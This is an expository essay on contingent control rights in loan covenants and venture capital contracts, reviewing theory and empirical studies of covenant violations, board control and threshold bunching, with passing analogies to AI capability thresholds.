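Some of the creditors' advantage comes from the model's assumptions that creditors get nothing from the wasteful projects and can stop them at once. Ebsim and colleagues include the waste because companies typically add capital while their earnings fall before a violation, and the model has difficulty reproducing this without it. But the covenant also makes managers look worse near the limit, because they cut investment there for fear of losing control.

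Luneva uses changes in companies' market value around the announcement of covenant amendments to estimate the cost of giving control to the wrong party. For an average company, that cost is about $136.4 million, or 7.4% of its market value, while an amendment costs about $4 million. The triggers are also fairly crude. If covenants never took control from a borrower who should keep it, they would miss about 31% of the cases in which the lender should have it. These estimates rest on a simple model in which the right decision-maker is always either the lender or the borrower, and they don't identify which of the two should control a given company.

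### Could a cleverer contract replace control rights?

Maskin and Tirole object that models of incomplete contracts still assume the parties are rational enough to know what each possible outcome would be worth to them. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, explains why the parties may need to know only these values, even if they cannot describe the outcomes themselves.

In a simple example, a researcher is working on an invention that would be worth 100 to a customer. Nobody can describe the invention until the research is done, so the contract lets the researcher describe it then. The customer can then either buy it for 80 or refuse it and pay nothing. The customer will buy a useful invention and refuse a useless one, so the researcher's reward is the same as if the contract had described the invention from the start.

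Promising the researcher 80 works only if the parties can rule out renegotiation. Otherwise the customer can pretend that a useful invention is worthless, refuse it and then bargain over it. If they split the gains evenly, the researcher gets 50 instead of the promised 80. Tirole shows that more elaborate contracts can give the researcher any share up to half, but no more. If she needs more than half to be properly motivated, the parties do no better with a contract than without one.

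Hart and Moore, and separately Ilya Segal, published a similar result in 1999 for investments that mainly benefit the person who makes them, but their version requires a large number of possible goods. Che and Hausch had shown in 1998 that when an investment mainly benefits the other side, as the researcher's does, the best contract may be no better than having no contract, even without a large number of possible goods.

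For loans, these replies seem stronger than the arguments they answer, because lenders and borrowers renegotiate constantly. But showing that clever contracts are much less effective doesn't prove that contingent control is the best of the simple ones. Tirole sympathizes with both camps and thinks the standard theory of complete contracts may yet explain why people rely on arrangements as simple as ownership.

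### People outside the contract

In all of these models, everyone affected by the decision is a party to the contract, so the best decision is the one that maximizes the parties' combined payoff. Tirole (2000), in *Corporate Governance*, lists others whom a company's decisions affect, including its employees, customers, suppliers, local communities and "potential pollutees". He writes that economists implicitly assume strong contracts or laws already protect these people, so investors need the control rights more, but that nobody has worked out this argument in detail. He also does not think that sharing control with everyone affected is an easy solution, because it would leave less income to promise investors, cause deadlocks and give managers no clear mission.

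If continuing after good news, in the table above, also did 50 of damage to the company's neighbours, the total would fall from 150 to 100, less than the 120 from restructuring. The bank's caution, excessive without that damage, would then be right. But the shareholders could pay the bank to agree to continue, because they would gain 40 and the bank would lose only 10. The neighbours would have no part in that negotiation, and neither would most of the people whom a dangerous AI model might harm.

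## What venture capital contracts say about control

Venture capitalists resemble the investors in these models more closely than most real investors do. They typically keep at least 20% of the profits on the companies they back, so they care a great deal about money, and they get few private benefits from control. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) therefore tests the theory against venture capital contracts. Kaplan and Strömberg asked 14 venture capital firms for the agreements from as many investments as they were willing to share, and received documents for 213 financing rounds in 119 start-ups. The rounds took place between 1986 and 1999, most after 1995, and investors committed a median of $4.5 million per round.

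The sample isn't random. Kaplan and Strömberg already had a relationship with all 14 firms, and the sample covers only 59% of the rounds the start-ups had completed. They think it is most likely biased towards better investors. That bias would matter little, because they wanted to know what sophisticated investors choose, not how well the companies did.

### Taking the share apart

An ordinary share gives its owner part of the company's value and votes in proportion. Venture capital contracts separate the two. Kaplan and Strömberg recorded four kinds of rights in these contracts. Cash flow rights divide the company's value if it does well. Voting rights cover decisions that go to shareholders, such as large acquisitions. Board rights determine who fills the seats on the board, which hires and fires the top managers. Liquidation rights determine who is paid first if the company closes or sells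 for little.

For equity and votes, they compared a good case, in which the founders meet every target and keep all their shares, with a bad case, in which the founders miss the targets and lose the shares they had yet to earn. For the board, they compared the seats on the day of the deal with those the contract prescribes if the company does badly.

| | Normal or good case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
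| Investors' average share of the equity | 47% | 55% |
| Investors have most of the votes | 53% of rounds | 69% |
| Founders have most of the votes | 24% | 12% |
| Investors have most of the board seats | 25% | 36% |
| Founders have most of the board seats | 14% | 12% |
| Neither has most of the board seats | 61% | 52% |

Liquidation rights vary much less. Investors are paid before the founders in all but one of the 213 rounds, and in more than 98% of rounds their claim is at least as large as their investment.

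Kaplan and Strömberg report that voting control can change with later events in 18% of all rounds and 25% of first rounds. They also report that 18% of rounds have a clause giving investors control of the board if the company does badly. But in their table, the share of boards with an investor majority rises by only about 10 percentage points, so many of these clauses apparently don't change who has the majority.

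### The conditions that move control

Some clauses look just like the triggers in the models. Kaplan and Strömberg summarize one as "If net worth below threshold, VC will get three more board seats". In another contract, the investor can vote all its shares, and so gain control, only if earnings before interest and taxes fall below a threshold. A third clause depends on an action by the company: "VC gets board majority if company fails to recruit a CEO within 9 months". Other conditions protect the founder. One founder could veto a sale of the company for three years as long as revenue and profit reached at least 80% of the business plan.

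However, contracts rarely make board control depend on conditions like these. The next table gives the share of rounds in which each right depends on each kind of condition. The last column also includes other rights, such as the founder's share of the equity.

| Condition | Votes | Board seats | Release of money | Any right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial performance | 5.6% | 0.5% | 4.2% | 17.4% |
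| Non-financial performance | 4.2% | 0% | 3.3% | 8.9% |
| A particular action | 0.5% | 0.5% | 8.9% | 11.3% |
| A missed dividend or redemption payment | 5.2% | 19.2% | 0% | 27.7% |
| A later share sale or valuation | 7.5% | 0% | 0.9% | 21.1% |

The 0.5% figure for board seats and financial performance represents a single contract. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) cites these figures as evidence that board rights typically don't depend on later events.

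The condition that matters for board control is a missed payment, often a failure to buy back the investors' shares when they ask. In 79% of rounds, investors can demand their money back after a set period, typically five years. About a third of the contracts with this right let investors take control of the board or sell the company if it can't pay. A company that loses its board because it failed to repay on a fixed date is in much the same position as a borrower in default, although Kaplan and Strömberg present contingent board rights as something more than default on a debt. They are legally correct, because the investors own shares.

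Non-financial milestones appear in these contracts, but they mostly affect money and shares. Founders earn shares when the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug or when a product gains important new functions, and investors release funds when clinical tests finish. No such milestone changed control of the board in any of the 213 rounds. An AI capability threshold would also be a non-financial trigger, so venture capital is a weaker precedent for it than the general claim that "control depends on performance" suggests.

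One reason may be that such milestones are hard to verify. Kaplan and Strömberg sorted 96 companies into five groups by the similarity of their contracts. In the two groups where founders had the most control, none of the 36 companies had a non-financial milestone. In the other three groups, between 14% and 21% did. Kaplan and Strömberg suggest that investors accept a vague condition only when they have enough control to decide whether the company has met it. They also offer the opposite explanation, that founders who have given up control insist on some written conditions to protect themselves.

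In about 40% of rounds, some of the founder's shares vest over time, so she loses the unvested shares and their votes if she leaves or the board dismisses her. Investors who control the board can therefore trigger this loss themselves, whereas in the models the trigger is a signal that neither side chooses.

### How a board majority changes hands

Each new funding round creates a new class of preferred shares, as Bengtsson and Sensoy (2009) explain in *Changing the Nexus*. Preferred shares have priority over the common shares that founders and employees own, and the contract can give each class the right to elect its own directors.

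Suppose a board has five seats. The founders' common shares elect two directors, the investors' preferred shares elect two, and the two sides agree on the fifth. The contract gives the investors three more seats if the company's net worth falls below a threshold. If that happens, the investors hold five of eight seats and can replace the chief executive or start looking for a buyer, even though no shares have changed hands and the founders may still own most of the company.

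Preferred shareholders often have contractual rights to block a merger or a large investment, but Ewens and Malenko stress that only the board can initiate one. Investors who want to sell the company but lack a board majority sometimes have to offer part of their own proceeds to win over the other directors.

Investors also give control back when a company does very well. In 95% of Kaplan and Strömberg's rounds, the preferred shares automatically convert to common shares under certain conditions, almost always a public offering that meets a minimum such as a set price. Conversion ends the special board seats, votes and liquidation rights that came with the preferred shares. The median contract requires an offering price of three times what the investors paid, a return of about 31% a year over four years.

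### The director with the deciding vote

On most boards in the sample, neither the founders nor the investors have a majority. Outside directors, whom the two sides choose together, decide any dispute. Aghion and Bolton's model doesn't include such directors. Kaplan and Strömberg treat these boards as similar to contingent control because they think the outsiders will probably side with the investors if the founder does badly.

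Broughman (2008), in *Independent Directors and Board Control in Venture Finance*, disputes this reading. He models the board as a form of arbitration in which the founder and the investor each propose an action and the independent director must pick one. A director with the deciding vote gives both sides a reason to compromise, whereas contingent control determines which side gets its way.

For example, suppose the investor wants to sell the company in two years, the founder in eight, and the director thinks five would be best. If the investor proposes two years, the founder can propose seven and win, because seven is closer to five. If the investor proposes four instead, the founder can win with five and a half. Both end up proposing five. Under contingent control, the company would be sold in year two or year eight unless the parties renegotiated. If the investor and founder are unsure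 what the director wants, their proposals will differ, but Broughman finds that letting the director decide can still work better than giving either side control.

Relying on an independent director also requires no verifiable trigger. The director can act on anything she sees in the boardroom, including things nobody could prove in court, but both sides have to trust her judgment and independence. A contract can also combine an independent director in normal times with extra investor seats if the company misses a target.

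Ewens and Malenko studied these directors in a much larger sample of 7,780 US start-ups that raised money between 2002 and 2017. They combined a commercial database with the notices that companies file with the US securities regulator when they sell shares privately. After the first round of funding, founders controlled 48% of boards, investors controlled 20%, and neither controlled the rest. By the fourth round, investors controlled about 62%. Control usually passed from founders to investors through a stage in which neither side had it. When founders lost control of a board from one year to the next, 71% of the time neither side then controlled it. When that stage ended, investors took control 85% of the time.

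Start-up boards are also more likely to have an independent director with the deciding vote when we would expect conflict. They are about 19% more likely to have such a director if the start-up's first investors include an investor with a record of replacing chief executives, and less likely if the investors have backed the same founder or chief executive before.

Between 20% and 30% of these directors are less independent than the rest because they had a past professional connection to one of the parties, nearly always the investors. If we count those directors as the investors' own, 10% to 13% of the boards with shared control become investor-controlled. Ewens and Malenko find that their main results still hold after this change, and note that a mediator only has to be less biased than the two sides.

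### From one round to the next

Contingent control becomes less common as a start-up raises more rounds of funding. In Kaplan and Strömberg's sample, voting control depended on later events in 25% of first rounds, 14% of second rounds and 9% of fourth or later rounds. Over the same rounds, the share in which investors had voting control regardless of later events rose from 41% to 71%. This fits the progression in Aghion and Bolton's model.

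Kaplan and Strömberg found that the parties also renegotiated some earlier rights in about 30% of later rounds, and believe the true figure is higher because their records are incomplete. The most common changes were to the share price at which preferred shares convert, which usually rose, and to the investors' liquidation claim. In five cases, the investors waived a funding milestone.

Bengtsson and Sensoy looked more closely at such changes in a preliminary study of 227 contracts, mostly from 2006 and 2007. They lacked complete data on board and voting rights, so they compared six terms that affect how the parties divide the money. In 58% of cases, all six were the same as in the company's previous round, although 82% of the companies had announced a new product, partner, senior manager or other important change between rounds. Contracts from different companies matched much less often.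 Only 5% had the same six terms as a contract from a similar company, and only 14% did even when the lead investor was the same.

Major renegotiations, in which earlier investors gave up shares or their special rights, occurred in only 6% of cases. Bengtsson and Sensoy found smaller changes in about half of the 40 contracts they checked for them, and nearly all of these changes brought the old terms closer to the new ones. New contracts were more likely to favour investors if the company's valuation had not risen since the last round. So even without a written trigger, investors can gain stronger rights after bad news when the company needs more money.

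### Whether staged funding does the same job

Investors rarely hand over all the money a start-up will need. Some commit a sum in a single round but release part of it only if the company meets agreed conditions. About 15% of the rounds Kaplan and Strömberg studied worked this way, and in two of them the company received 5% of the committed sum at the start.

This kind of staging does not seem to replace contingent control. Among first-round contracts, 26% of those with staged money made board control contingent, compared with about 10% of the others. The staged contracts also gave investors permanent board control much more often. Kaplan and Strömberg conclude that these protections are mostly complements, so a cautious investor making a large commitment asks for several at once.

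Staging between rounds is a more plausible substitute. Even if a start-up receives all of a round's money immediately, it usually has to raise more later, after 14 months on average in Bengtsson and Sensoy's sample. The investors can then refuse, or ask for more board seats before investing more, without having to prove to a court that the company missed a target. Ewens and Malenko report that the parties almost always negotiate the right to elect directors when the company raises money, so each round is a chance to reconsider who controls the company.

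But the investors' power then depends on how badly the company needs their money. Founders have gained power as capital has become easier to find. Investors controlled the board after the second funding round in 60% of start-ups that first raised money in 2003, but in only about 25% of those that first did so in 2013. A founder with several willing investors can keep control even after a disappointing year, when a written trigger would have transferred it.

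Written triggers may also have become rarer. Ewens and Malenko count board seats rather than contingent clauses, but they cite other research showing a decline in redemption rights. That decline probably removed many of the clauses that made board control contingent in the 1990s, because those clauses took effect when a company missed a redemption payment. Shared boards stayed about as common as before.

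### How well the theory fits

Good evidence supports the link between money and control. Kaplan and Strömberg found that investors were almost 30% more likely to have full voting control if the company had no revenue yet, and 20% less likely if the founder had already built a successful company. Ewens and Malenko tested the link more cleanly by studying what happened after Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, which meant internet start-ups no longer had to buy so much hardware. In the industries that benefited most, investor control of the board after the first round fell by about a quarter relative to other industries, and founder control rose by about a fifth, as Aghion and Bolton's model predicts.

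The contracts fit some other theories less well. Several models of debt assume that contracts cannot depend on profits because founders can hide them from a court, yet 17% of the rounds have terms that depend on financial performance. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument relies on two outsiders with opposite biases, but in a typical start-up the same investors are paid first, like lenders, if the company does badly and share in the gains, like shareholders, if it does well. The models also treat control as a single right held by one party, whereas a founder may hold most of the shareholder votes while an outsider has the deciding vote on the board.

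Investors in Kaplan and Strömberg's sample were more likely to control the board when the company's share price had risen strongly since the first round, even though, as Hart noted, the contracts don't give investors control because a company has done well. A growing company needs more money, and its founders give up board seats to get it. Founders may therefore lose control as the company succeeds, but through a series of negotiations in which they can refuse.

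A sample of contracts can show which terms the parties chose but not whether those terms work. Some may not even have been deliberate choices, since Bengtsson and Sensoy's findings suggest that the parties may have copied them from the previous round. Kaplan and Strömberg did not try to measure the clauses' effect on performance. Comparing companies with and without a clause would be misleading, because investors ask for more control over start-ups with unproven founders and no revenue, which are riskier to begin with. A clause could therefore help every company that adopts it and still appear mostly in companies that fail.

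## What happens to firms when lenders gain control

Studies of loans face the same difficulty, because a company that breaches a covenant is usually doing badly already and might have cut its spending even if its lender had done nothing. But covenants move control at an exact number, and thousands of companies have come close to one, which gives economists a way to separate the lender's influence from the company's own troubles.

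A loan might require the borrower to keep a net worth of at least $1 billion. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, argue that a borrower with $1.05 billion should differ little from one with $0.95 billion, except that the second borrower's lender has the right to demand repayment. If companies just below the threshold invest much less than companies just above it, the shift in control is the likely reason. Economists call this method *regression discontinuity*.

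Investment would probably fall gradually as net worth fell even without a covenant, because weaker companies have less money and fewer good projects. The method sets this gradual decline aside and looks for a sudden drop at the threshold. Chava and Roberts estimate the drop with an equation of this form:

Investment this quarter = β × (breach last quarter) + controls + company constant + quarter constant + error

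β measures the effect of the shift in control on investment. The company constant compares each borrower with itself at other times, and the quarter constant removes the effects of recessions and booms that affect everyone. The controls include cash flow, market value and, in some versions, the distance between the ratio and its threshold, which accounts for the gradual decline. β would be misleading only if something else that affects investment also jumped exactly at the threshold.

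### Investment

Chava and Roberts studied loans made to US companies between 1994 and 2005 that required a minimum net worth or a minimum current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term liabilities). The net worth group had 1,100 companies and the current ratio group had 499, and about a third of each group breached the covenant at some point. The estimated effect of a breach is smaller when the comparison is fairer.

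| Comparison | Fall in quarterly investment, in points of capital |
|---|---|
| Raw gap between quarters in breach and other quarters | 1.9 to 2.7 |
| With company and quarter constants | 1.5 |
| Also adjusting for cash flow and market value | 1.2 |
| Also adjusting for distance from the threshold | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Only observations within 20% of the threshold | 0.7 to 1.0 |

At least half of the raw gap therefore seems to come from the companies' own troubles. The remaining drop of one percentage point is still large. These companies normally invest 7% to 8% of their capital each quarter, so it is a cut of about 13%.

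Investment fell much more at some firms than at others. It fell by 1.7 points at firms that had never dealt with their lenders before, but didn't fall at firms that had borrowed from theirs at least three times. It fell by 2.3 points at firms with a single lender and by only 0.3 at firms with more than five. Chava and Roberts think that managers who borrow from many lenders have less reason to misbehave, so there is less for the lenders to correct. A simpler possible explanation is that a single lender can decide to intervene more easily than a group of six can.

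These estimates apply to companies near their thresholds. They don't show what a lender would do with control of a thriving company, or what would happen if the threshold were much stricter. They also leave out companies that cut investment to avoid a breach, so the covenant's full effect may be larger than estimated.

Breaches may also be mismeasured. Chava and Roberts infer them by comparing company accounts with thresholds in a loan database, but the parties may have changed a threshold since signing. The study uses net worth and the current ratio partly because these have standard definitions, whereas "debt" can mean long-term debt, secured debt or several other things depending on the contract. Random errors in identifying breaches usually make an effect look smaller than it is, but they do more harm to estimates of how often lenders act. Griffin and colleagues mention a calculation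 that lenders enforce only 11% of breaches, and other researchers' warning that many of those breaches may be errors in the data.

Finally, the method works only if companies can't control exactly which side of the covenant threshold they fall on. They have a strong incentive to try, but Chava and Roberts get much the same result after adjusting for signs of accounting manipulation.

### From breach to new terms

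On September 30, 2005, Digital Generation Systems was in breach of a limit on its leverage ratio, so its lenders could have demanded the whole loan back.

Digital Generation Systems' lenders instead granted a waiver on November 9. In return, they cut its credit line from $15.0 million to $4.5 million, raised the interest rate by one percentage point and halved the amount it could spend on buildings and equipment. They also tightened the limits on dividends and on payments between its subsidiaries, and began checking the spending limit every quarter rather than once a year. Nini and colleagues, who describe the case, found no mention of an approaching default in the company's filing. The company's cash flow was very strong the following year. The lenders may have helped, or the company may never have been in much danger.

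Commercial lenders told Chava and Roberts that after a breach they often charge extra fees, ask for monthly or even weekly reports, and sometimes "advise" managers to spend less. The restaurant company Chart House postponed remodelling in 2003 while it waited for the outcome of talks with its lenders. Its managers still had the authority to go ahead, but they could hardly start an expensive building programme while asking for leniency.

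Roberts and Sufi read the filings of a random sample of violators, and found that one in three reported that lenders had reduced the credit line, raised the interest rate or demanded more collateral. Only 4% of violators left their lenders within two quarters, presumably because nobody else offered better terms.

Roberts and Sufi also measured changes in borrowing at 6,381 listed US companies between 1996 and 2005. Before a violation, the average company was increasing its debt by 0.8% of its assets each quarter. Two quarters afterwards, it was reducing its debt by 0.25%. Adjusting for other differences, they estimate that a violation lowers net borrowing by about 0.7% of assets in the next quarter. The drop is nearly 1.5% for a company's first violation in a year but only 0.3% for later ones, and it is much larger for companies without a credit rating, which have fewer other sources of funding.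 Companies didn't make up the difference by selling shares.

Roberts and Sufi use a different main design from Chava and Roberts because they know which companies reported a breach, but usually not where the threshold was. They adjust for the ratios that lenders commonly write into covenants, including squared and other nonlinear terms. This works if managers wouldn't have changed their borrowing abruptly at the same ratio anyway. Roberts and Sufi consider such a change unlikely because borrowers and lenders often fight over where to put the threshold. A standard regression discontinuity gave a nearly identical result.

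Nini and colleagues compared loans that companies took out within six months of a violation with the earlier loans they replaced. The new loans were smaller, shorter and more expensive, and they more often required collateral. Lenders usually relaxed the ratio that the company had breached, since it could no longer meet the old one, but they were more likely to require a minimum level of earnings and limit capital spending. Such spending limits are common even without a violation. In an earlier paper, *Creditor control rights and firm investment policy* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009), the same economists found them in 32% of private credit agreements, and more often when the borrower's credit was getting worse.

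Liquidation is rare after a violation. In the 2009 draft of their later study, Nini and colleagues found that almost 40% of 8,945 US companies violated a loan covenant at some point between 1997 and 2008. Within a year, about 7% of new violators had disappeared from the data because of financial distress, compared with 3% of other companies. Among companies with similar results and market values, the difference was only 1 to 1.5 percentage points. The typical violator still had positive cash flow and a market value above the book value of its assets.

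Credit ratings show a similar pattern. According to Roberts and Sufi, companies rated BB, just below investment grade, have a 6.8% chance of violating a covenant within a year but only a 0.9% chance of missing a payment. For the lowest-rated companies, the two probabilities are almost the same. Financial covenants therefore give lenders the most extra warning about companies in middling health.

### Chief executives and company value

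Lender liability laws discourage lenders from interfering directly in management, but lenders can still tell the board what would make a waiver easier to get. After Krispy Kreme violated a covenant, its concessions included replacing its chief executive with a turnaround specialist.

Nini and colleagues looked for this pattern among companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies. In an ordinary quarter before a violation, about 1.5% of chief executives were forced out. The figure rose to 3% in the quarter of the violation and almost 4% in the next. Results had been getting worse for at least a year before the violation, but the dismissal rate had barely changed during that time. The rise was similar at the violators that investors valued most highly, so it wasn't limited to companies with poor prospects.

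This is good evidence that the violation mattered, but weaker evidence that lenders asked for the dismissals. A board might decide on its own to dismiss a chief executive who has led the company into a breach. Firms also hired many more turnaround consultants in the same quarters, some of whom lenders already know. Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano find that the number of independent directors rises by about 24% after violations, and that most of the new ones have links to creditors.

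Nini and colleagues conclude that creditors' actions increase the value of the average firm that violates a loan covenant. Operating cash flow fell for five quarters before the violation, then rose over three quarters by 5% of assets at an annual rate. Share prices dropped on average in the month a firm first reported its violation, but over the following months shareholders earned about 5% a year more than on comparable investments.

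The initial drop is only weak evidence against this, because a breach also reveals that the company is in trouble. A more serious objection is that companies often recover from a bad run on their own, but Nini and colleagues tested this and found that it couldn't explain the rebound in cash flow. Still, the claim about value is less secure than the one about investment, because a company's performance depends on far more than a single spending decision. A 1993 study by Messod Beneish and Eric Press estimated that violations cost shareholders between 1.2% and 2% of the value of their shares.

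When investment falls after a lender gains control, the lender may have stopped a wasteful project or, like the tough lender in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a good one. Chava and Roberts warn against assuming that the project was wasteful.

### Jobs and factories

Ersahin, Irani and Le (2019), in *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms*, matched loan covenant violations between 1996 and 2009 with confidential US Census Bureau records of individual workplaces. Their sample has about 21,000 company-years and two million workplace-years. After a new violation, employment was about 4 percentage points lower than at similar companies without one.

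The cuts were larger at workplaces outside the company's main industry, where employment fell by 9.3 points, and at its less productive factories, where it fell by 10.7 points. Violators were 2.4 points more likely to close at least one workplace, although about half of all companies do so in a given year.

Ersahin and colleagues found cuts almost exclusively at workplaces that were both risky and unproductive. A lender's fear of losses alone doesn't easily explain this, because we would expect lenders who cared only about safety to cut risky operations whether or not they were productive.

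They also looked for private benefits to managers, which company accounts don't normally show. As signs of these, they used projects the chief executive had recently launched and workplaces near his or her childhood home, which earlier research had found that bosses favour more than results justify. Cuts after a violation were especially large at both. This is unusually direct support for the idea behind Aghion and Bolton's model, that an outsider who doesn't share the manager's attachments may make better decisions when money is tight. But the pattern appeared only where the company's main lenders had previous experience in its industry.

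Falato and Liang (2016), in *Do Creditor Rights Increase Employment Risk?*, estimate that a covenant violation reduces a company's workforce by about 10% in a year and raises the probability of layoffs by 3 percentage points, from a normal level of 9%. Other researchers have found workforce reductions of about 27% around a bond default and at least 50% around a bankruptcy, so a covenant violation is the mildest of the three events, but it is also by far the most common.

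Their design follows Chava and Roberts's. A 2014 draft by Falato and Liang, with the same title, covers 2,153 US companies between 1994 and 2010. It excludes companies going through bankruptcies, mergers or sales of divisions, because these would change the number of employees for other reasons. The draft also quotes companies that linked job cuts to a breach. For example, while negotiating with Wells Fargo in early 2008, Interpharm Holdings submitted a plan to cut its payroll and headcount by about 20%.

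Falato and Liang's 10% estimate is more than double the basic estimate of Ersahin and colleagues. Part of the gap may arise because Falato and Liang infer violations from covenant thresholds, while Ersahin and colleagues mainly use violations that companies reported.

Some of the shareholders' gain could therefore have come from workers. Falato and Liang found deeper job cuts in industries with weak unions, and cuts more than twice as large in recessions, when dismissed workers have the most trouble finding another job. Where unions were strong, companies cut investment more instead. Lenders also seem to charge more when unions are stronger. Employers whose workers narrowly voted to unionise paid higher interest on new loans than employers whose workers narrowly voted against it.

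But the cuts at unproductive factories suggest that some of these jobs cost more than they produced, and a strong union may protect such jobs along with productive ones. Employee counts can't settle this because they don't show what workers earned after leaving. Like the other outsiders Tirole lists, workers have no part in waiver talks, and a rise in the company's value doesn't include their losses.

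### Fewer violations

The data behind most of these studies end around 2010, and covenants have become much looser since the late 1990s. Griffin and colleagues report that the average loan to a listed US company had about 2.75 financial covenants in the late 1990s and just over 1.5 by 2016. Breaching the tightest covenant in an average loan also came to require a larger fall in the relevant ratio, from half a standard deviation in the late 1990s to three times that in recent years. The share of companies reporting a violation fell by about 70% between 1997 and 2019.

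Whether this is worrying depends on which violations have disappeared. Griffin and colleagues count a violator as distressed if its lenders made a serious change to the loan, and a company without a violation as distressed if it filed for bankruptcy within a year. Their results per 1,000 company-years are roughly as follows.

| | Distressed | Not distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 25 | 29 |
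| No violation | 11 | 936 |

About 3.6% of all companies were distressed, compared with 46% of those that had a violation. The trigger is therefore very informative, even though most of the companies it flags are not distressed. When distress is rare, a test that wrongly flags just 3% of healthy companies can still produce more false alarms than correct ones.

The classification is open to question because it relies on what lenders did. If a lender used a harmless breach to charge a healthy company more interest, perhaps because the lender was short of money, that company would count as distressed.

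In their model, the two sides choose the threshold that minimises the expected cost of mistakes:

Expected cost = (1 − D) × FPR × cost of a false alarm + D × FNR × cost of a missed one

From the late 1990s to 2019, the share of healthy companies that violated a covenant fell from over 5% to under 0.5%. The share of distressed companies that didn't violate one rose from below 30% to nearly 50%, mostly after the financial crisis. If the share of companies in distress stays at 3.6%, the looser covenants avoid about 43 false alarms per 1,000 company-years and miss about 7 more distressed companies. The change is therefore a net benefit if missing a distressed company does less than about six times as much harm as a false alarm.

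Griffin and colleagues also estimated the cost of a missed alarm by examining 403 bankruptcies, about half of which followed a covenant violation in the previous year. When there had been no violation, creditors recovered around 10 percentage points less of what they were owed. Given that loss, the looser covenants make sense only if a false alarm costs more than about 1.7% of the company's debt. That seems high for a review that ends in a waiver, though the estimate is rough because companies that go bankrupt without a violation may differ in other ways.

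The cost is more plausible for large loans, where many lenders have to agree on that waiver. Borrowers have become larger and their lenders more dispersed, and Griffin and colleagues attribute most of the decline in violations to such changes. They attribute part of the rest to investors worrying less about risk in the 2010s. They found no sign that companies had become better at adjusting their figures to avoid a breach.

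### Restrictions without a change of control

Covenants loosened most in leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. "Covenant-lite" loans, which rely on incurrence covenants instead of maintenance covenants, grew from just over 10% of that market in 2007 to more than 80% in 2020, according to *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects* (Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli, 2022).

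An example with two identical companies shows how maintenance covenants differ from incurrence covenants. Each company has borrowed $100 and agreed to a limit of five on its ratio of debt to earnings. Company A has a maintenance covenant, so if its earnings collapse and the ratio reaches six, it is in default at the next quarterly test and its lenders gain control. Company B has an incurrence covenant. At a ratio of six, it is still in good standing and its lenders can't demand anything, but the contract bars it from actions such as paying dividends, borrowing more or buying another company.

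Company B's managers stay in charge, so we might expect their behaviour to change less. Bräuning and colleagues tested this by reading the contracts of leveraged loans from 2017 to 2019 by hand, because the usual database had covenant information for only 11% of the covenant-lite loans. They followed the borrowers on 278 loans to the end of 2020 and applied Chava and Roberts's method.

| After the company crosses the threshold | Incurrence covenant | Maintenance covenant |
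|---|---|---|
| Fall in quarterly investment, in points of capital | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| Fall in debt, in points of assets | 2.66 | 1.58 |

The fall in investment under the maintenance covenant is very close to what Chava and Roberts found in different loans more than a decade earlier. Surprisingly, investment fell twice as much under the covenant that doesn't shift control to lenders. Most of the listed restrictions hurt shareholders directly, especially the limit on dividends, so managers have a strong reason to get the ratio back down. They can do that by repaying debt, selling assets or putting off new projects. The effect remained when Bräuning and colleagues left out the loans that restrict investment itself.

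Incurrence thresholds, which trigger a list of forbidden actions, are tighter than maintenance covenants, which transfer control to lenders. The average debt limit is 3.6 times earnings for the former and 4.4 for the latter. Companies with both in the same loan crossed the incurrence threshold almost a year before they breached the maintenance covenant, if they ever did. By the time their lenders gained control, they had already cut investment and had less left to cut. The results therefore don't show that a list of forbidden actions is more powerful than a transfer of control. Many of the observations also come from the pandemic, when companies were cutting back for other reasons, though the results hold when comparing companies in the same industry.

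The finding weakens the assumption that the effects measured in the earlier studies require a change of control. Some of the drop in investment probably comes from managers trying to get back within a covenant's limits, whoever is in charge. A capability threshold that obliges a developer to add specified safeguards, but leaves its leaders to decide everything else, resembles an incurrence covenant more than a maintenance covenant.

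A lender can waive a harmless breach of a maintenance covenant, but the restrictions in an incurrence covenant stay in force, even after a false alarm, until the ratio improves or the lenders agree to change the contract. Covenant-lite loans usually have many lenders, so that agreement may be slow. The restrictions are also written at signing, so they cannot target a particular unproductive factory or a project that survives mainly because the chief executive likes it.

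## How parties manage the figures just short of a trigger

If managers can adjust their figures to stay just inside a covenant threshold, lenders don't gain control of troubled borrowers. Economists who compare companies on either side of the threshold then misjudge what lenders do when they have control.

### How to detect bunching

Suppose a researcher collects the debt ratios of companies whose loans all limit that ratio to 4.0, and counts the companies in each interval of 0.1. The counts in this example are invented.

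| Ratio | Companies | Smooth curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5–3.6 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3.6–3.7 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 3.7–3.8 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 3.8–3.9 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 3.9–4.0 | 96 | 60 | +36 |
| 4.0–4.1 | 18 | 50 | −32 |
| 4.1–4.2 | 36 | 40 | −4 |
| 4.2–4.3 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 4.3–4.4 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The researcher leaves out the intervals closest to the limit, where managers may have interfered, and fits a smooth curve to the rest to estimate how many companies would be near the limit if nobody cared about it. Here the curve is a straight line that falls by 10 companies per interval. The actual count is 36 above the line just inside the limit and 36 below it just outside, so it looks as if 36 of the 90 companies that would have been between 4.0 and 4.2 found a way to comply. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because a count that should be 60 typically varies by only about 8, the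 square root of 60.

The result depends on the width of the intervals. If they were 0.5 wide, the one just inside the limit would contain 436 companies instead of an expected 400, a gap that chance could plausibly produce. Very narrow intervals contain too few companies to show anything. The method also assumes that the distribution would be smooth if companies did not manage their ratios. Lenders set limits with the borrower's expected ratio in mind, so ratios would cluster inside the limit anyway, but the number of companies should then change gradually from one interval to the next, without a sudden drop at the limit.

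### Bunching in real loans

In accounting research, the "debt covenant hypothesis" is the idea that managers choose their accounting to avoid a breach. Early tests often used a company's overall debt level to estimate how close it was to breaching a covenant. Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, measured the distance directly with Dealscan, a database of private loan agreements, and found that the debt level was a fairly poor substitute. They found clear support for the hypothesis, as more loans than expected just met their covenants. They also found that lenders set covenants tightly, as "trip wires".

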